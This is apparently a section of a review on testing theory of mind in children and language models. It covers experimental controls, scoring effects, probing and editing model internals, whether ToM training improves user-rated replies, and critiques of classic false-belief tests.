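A player can fail an interactive test even though she understands her partner, or pass it without thinking about her partner at all. These two possibilities need different controls.

| Cause | What might happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Failure: planning | The player can't find a sequence of moves that works | A puzzle with the same structure and no minds in it |
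| Failure: memory | She forgets where things are | Questions about plain facts, or a written record |
| Failure: rules | She doesn't know what a move does | Practice rounds, and questions about the rules |
| Failure: uncooperative partner | The partner ignores a clear signal | A scripted partner that responds to every clear signal |
| Failure: different goal | She would rather be honest or fair than win | A version in which winning and her other goals agree |
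| Success: rhetoric | Her fluent talk would win over any listener | The same messages sent to listeners with other beliefs |
| Success: helpful partner | The partner makes sense of a vague message | The same partner, given uninformative messages |
| Success: fixed habit | She does what usually works | Items on which the habit leads to the wrong action |

Several studies include such controls. Comparing REVEALED with HIDDEN separates the ability to choose facts from the ability to find out which ones matter, and the full-information check in *EnactToM* is meant to exclude tasks that agents fail for physical reasons.

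For planning, the best control keeps the task the same but removes the need to reason about a mind. In the false-photograph task, somebody photographs the marble in the basket, Anne moves it to the box, and the question is where the marble is in the picture. Sahin and colleagues also used a version in Python, a programming language, where a copy of a list keeps its old contents when the original changes, but a second name for the same list shows the new contents. A model that fails these versions as well as the false-belief task about Sally has trouble keeping an old state apart from a new one.

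Written questions need controls for memory and comprehension too. The test battery in *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS* includes questions about what happened in each story and about facts unrelated to anyone's mind. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker’s intention* describes an earlier study in which people's scores for reasoning about characters' minds correlated highly with their scores for understanding the story, so the experimenters could not tell which ability had helped people recognise indirect requests in a separate task.

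Subjects can also fail because their own knowledge interferes with judging what someone else believes. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) found that younger children were as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that did not require them to ignore their own knowledge. Call and Tomasello's sticker game also removed this requirement, but its results showed no sign of the same benefit.

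A weak partner can make a competent player look bad. Suppose a player signals clearly in 60 per cent of games and her partner acts on 60 per cent of clear signals. If the pair can win only when both succeed, they win 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of games. Both kinds of failure occurred in Yan and colleagues' box game.

A researcher can control for rhetoric by comparing how well a message works on its intended listener and on someone else. Suppose a persuader's opening messages win over 60 per cent of the listeners they were meant for and 50 per cent of listeners with different beliefs and values. Fitting the message to the listener then accounts for only 10 points of her success. This comparison works best for a single message, because in a longer conversation the persuader's later messages would not fit the new listener's replies.

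### Scoring rules that create a gap

The way a researcher adds up the answers can produce a gap between reporting and acting where none exists. Suppose a player has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of five questions correctly, and her answers are independent. She gets all five right with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If acting also involves five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, the player completes 59 per cent of the tasks. A researcher who scores each question separately but each task as a whole will report 90 per cent for knowing and 59 per cent for doing, although she is equally reliable at both. In practice the answers are rarely independent. If all her mistakes fall on the same stories, she gets all five answers right 90 per cent of the time, but if she never makes two mistakes on one story, she does so only 50 per cent of the time.

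A failure on a children's test can also be hard to interpret. In one task in *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a child earned a point only by answering four questions correctly, including a control question and a second-order question. A child who gets each one right 90 per cent of the time would earn the point about 66 per cent of the time. The rule helps exclude lucky guesses, since a child who guessed on four yes-or-no questions would earn the point about once in 16 attempts. But a zero may mean that the child misunderstood the belief or only that she forgot a fact.

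Two players can have the same average success rate over repeated runs but differ greatly in how often they succeed at least once or every time. If a player has the same chance *p* of success in each of three independent runs, she succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³ and every time with probability *p*³.

| | Average | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
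| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Always completes half the tasks and never the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The best measure depends on the claim. A single success can show that an agent is capable of a deception that requires a long and unlikely plan. It is much weaker evidence on a multiple-choice test, where someone guessing among four options has a 58 per cent chance of being right at least once in three attempts. If the claim is that an agent can be relied on to keep a partner informed, the better measure is how often it succeeds in all of several attempts.

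### Why a model may know and not act

A gap between what a model reports and what it does may remain even after a researcher has excluded these other causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* offers three explanations. The model may lack the ability to turn a belief into a suitable action. It may have the ability but use it only when something prompts it, such as a story that looks like a theory-of-mind test. Or it may represent the partner's belief during the game, with little connection between that representation and its choice of move.

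Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared the first two explanations in three small open models, using SimpleToM, the benchmark about hidden problems such as mouldy crisps. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent, and adding a little training on a related question raised it to 69.7 per cent. The model could therefore make many of these predictions when reminded of what the character believed.

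Such improvements are fairly good evidence against a complete lack of ability, but they do not show that the model already had all the information it needed. As Saxena and colleagues point out, a reminder or a worked example adds information. An example can also teach a model which kind of answer is usually right. When Llama-3.1-8B was given one answered question first, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0 per cent, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. If the example had simply led the model to apply its understanding of the character, both should have improved.

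Reminders do not always help much. DynToM is a benchmark that tests whether models can track how characters' mental states change from one scene to the next. When given a table of those mental states, Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent correct, and Llama-3.1-8B from 19.7 to 22.0 per cent. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini agents received explicit descriptions of what others believed, but did not consistently use them to interpret what a speaker meant and choose an action. A lack of ability seems to explain these failures better than a lack of prompting, at least for these models and tasks.

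Changing the prompt cannot easily distinguish the second explanation from the third, because a reminder could help under either. Researchers therefore examine the model's internal activity, often with a probe, a simple program trained to read information from it, such as what a character believes. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

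Some of these edits have large effects on answers to written questions, which shows that the representations are connected to what the models answer. Sahin and colleagues changed the output of 22 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that help Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct track outdated beliefs, and this pushed the model strongly towards the other answer. On questions about beliefs, a change calculated from stories about photographs worked about as well as one calculated from stories about beliefs. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for studying the mechanisms of models amplified heads involved in beliefs, which improved answers about beliefs more reliably than a hint in the prompt did.

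The connection to moves in a game looks weaker. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers changed what models represented about an opponent during play. In a simple form of poker, they pushed a model towards believing its opponent held a stronger card, then compared its play with its play when the opponent really did. In repeated games like Rock, Paper, Scissors, changing the opponent's represented strategy moved the model's own strategy in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of 300 trials. The figure would be roughly 50 per cent if the change had no effect, so the connection is real but unreliable.

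This is good evidence that represented beliefs influence moves, and weaker evidence that the model uses them poorly. A probe may find a pattern that correlates with the belief but isn't the one the model relies on. Editing that pattern would have little effect even if the model used beliefs well. A researcher can check this by making the same edit and asking the model what its opponent will do. If its answer changes but its move does not, the problem is in how the model uses the belief to choose a move. If neither changes, the edit probably didn't change the belief.

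The gap also appears where there is no other mind to understand. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then moved that way anyway. To measure such failures, they divided the value that a move is expected to lose into two parts:

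expected loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the true state

The belief–action gap is the part of the model's loss that comes from not choosing the best move given its beliefs. The rest comes from its uncertainty about where it is or what it has. When the model reasoned before moving, the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. But the researchers had to estimate both the model's beliefs and how much it valued each position. Their estimate of those values predicted only 29.2 per cent of the moves the model made in new positions when it didn't reason first. Guessing among four directions would give 25 per cent, so the 0.467 figure is not very trustworthy.

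The interventions by Okcu and colleagues are more informative. When they gave the model the written reasoning from a different decision, its move followed that reasoning. Editing the model's internal activity gave them only limited control. If this holds for social tasks, a reminder could improve a model's play by adding words to its reasoning, even if the belief the model already represented had little influence on its choice.

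| | Ability absent | Present but not triggered | Represented but not connected to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe looks for the partner's belief during ordinary play | May or may not find it | Finds little until something prompts the model | Finds it |
| The researcher states the belief in the prompt | Play stays poor | Play improves | Play may improve, because the words offer another route |
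| The researcher edits the represented belief | Play stays poor | Adding the belief improves play | Answers about the belief change, but play hardly does |

*Agentic Large Language Models* proposes making such edits during Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players have to reason about what others know without being asked about it. The experiments with opponents come close to this, but a full test would also need the other two rows of the table. Different explanations might also be true of different models, or of the same model on different tasks.

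### Whether higher scores help users

If answering questions about minds and dealing with people depend on the same ability, then improving a model's answers should make it a better partner. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, using four methods that other researchers had developed to raise scores on story tests. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate the user's problems and the other to take the user's perspective. The others were supervised training on correct answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They could not apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

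No method produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, such as solving mathematics problems, editing documents and writing code with a simulated user. On one set of problems, changes in overall accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.76 percentage points to a gain of 0.25. Results were somewhat better in simulated conversations about emotional problems, where both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating on one set from 7.37 to 7.58. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct by 0.35 and 0.40 points on the two sets.

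The researchers then recruited 100 people, 50 for each model. Each person chose a topic, such as a break-up, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In every round, they saw one unlabelled reply from each version of the model, in random order, and ranked the replies from best to worst.

| | GPT-4o: average rank | GPT-4o: ranked first | Llama-3.1-8B: average rank | Llama-3.1-8B: ranked first |
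|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking prompt | 2.43 | 26.5% | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| Anticipation prompt | 2.48 | 29.1% | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| Supervised training | 2.56 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | Not tested | Not tested | 3.08 | 11.3% |
| Unchanged model | 2.53 | 21.9% | 3.09 | 19.2% |

Random ranking would have given an average rank of 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama, so these results are close to chance. Kendall's W, which measures how much people agree on a ranking from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = 0.94).

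The study could have missed a modest preference. Gong and colleagues calculated that 37 people per group would be enough to detect a W of 0.10 in most cases. To see what that means, consider a choice between only two replies, where a share *s* of people prefer the first. Then

W = (2*s* − 1)²

and a W of 0.10 means that about 66 per cent of people prefer the same reply. A 55–45 preference gives a W of only 0.01, and a researcher would need nearly 800 people to detect it equally reliably. A company with millions of users might still care about an improvement of that size.

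Most of the methods also did little to raise test scores. On one story test, they raised GPT-4o's score from 49.0 per cent to between 50.7 and 52.0 per cent, and the perspective-taking prompt slightly lowered both models' scores on another. People would be unlikely to notice the effects of such small changes. The exception was reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's score on the second test from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent, but people ranked that version first less often than any other. This is the study's best evidence that a higher test score need not lead people to rank a model higher, though it comes from one small model and one kind of training.

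The conversation format may also have hidden some benefits. The reply a person ranked first became part of the conversation, and all versions continued from there. No version could steer a conversation for three rounds, so the study could not detect an advantage that comes from gradually learning what somebody needs. Some participants did complain that the models "just jump into solutions" when they should have asked questions first. In MindGames, o1-preview and o3 also failed to ask questions first.

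The people in this study discussed only emotional problems, and both models date from 2024. The study is good evidence that these four methods made no large, noticeable difference to single replies from those models. It is much weaker evidence about current models, or about training that improves how a model acts with a partner over a whole conversation.

### Tests that do not require theory of mind

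A higher score may also fail to carry over because the test never measured theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests and argued that most do not require representing another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state at all. If they are right, two tests might correlate weakly in adults because one measures theory of mind and the other a simpler ability, such as recognising facial expressions.

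They proposed two criteria, which *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* calls mentalising and nonmerging. A test meets the mentalising criterion if people have to attribute a mental state to pass, so that simpler processes cannot explain their success. It meets the nonmerging criterion if they also have to keep the other person's mental state apart from their own. A test in which Sally and the player both know that the marble is in the box fails the nonmerging criterion, because the player can ignore Sally and still answer correctly from her own knowledge.

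Many widely used tests look doubtful by these standards. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people see photographs of the area around somebody's eyes and choose one of four words to describe what that person is thinking or feeling. They could do this by learning which word goes with which expression, and nothing in the photograph conflicts with what they know or feel themselves.

According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, Quesque and Rossetti accept false-belief tasks as an adequate measure. These tasks clearly meet the nonmerging criterion, because Sally's belief and the test-taker's knowledge lead to different answers. They meet the mentalising criterion only in versions that a child cannot pass with the last-seen rule.

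Terminology adds to the difficulty, since researchers have used "theory of mind" for abilities as different as following a gaze and working out a double bluff. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, and its 43 authors include Baillargeon and Perner, who disagree about whether infants understand false beliefs.

Interactive tests can fail to meet the same two criteria. If a partner always plays Rock, a player can beat him without attributing any mental states to him, so that game does not meet the mentalising criterion even if the player's regret is low. A helping task does not meet the nonmerging criterion if the helper and the person she helps know the same things. In MindGames, the persuader always knows facts that the target lacks, so she has to keep the two sets of knowledge separate to win reliably against the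 bot, though she can win some games by trial and error.
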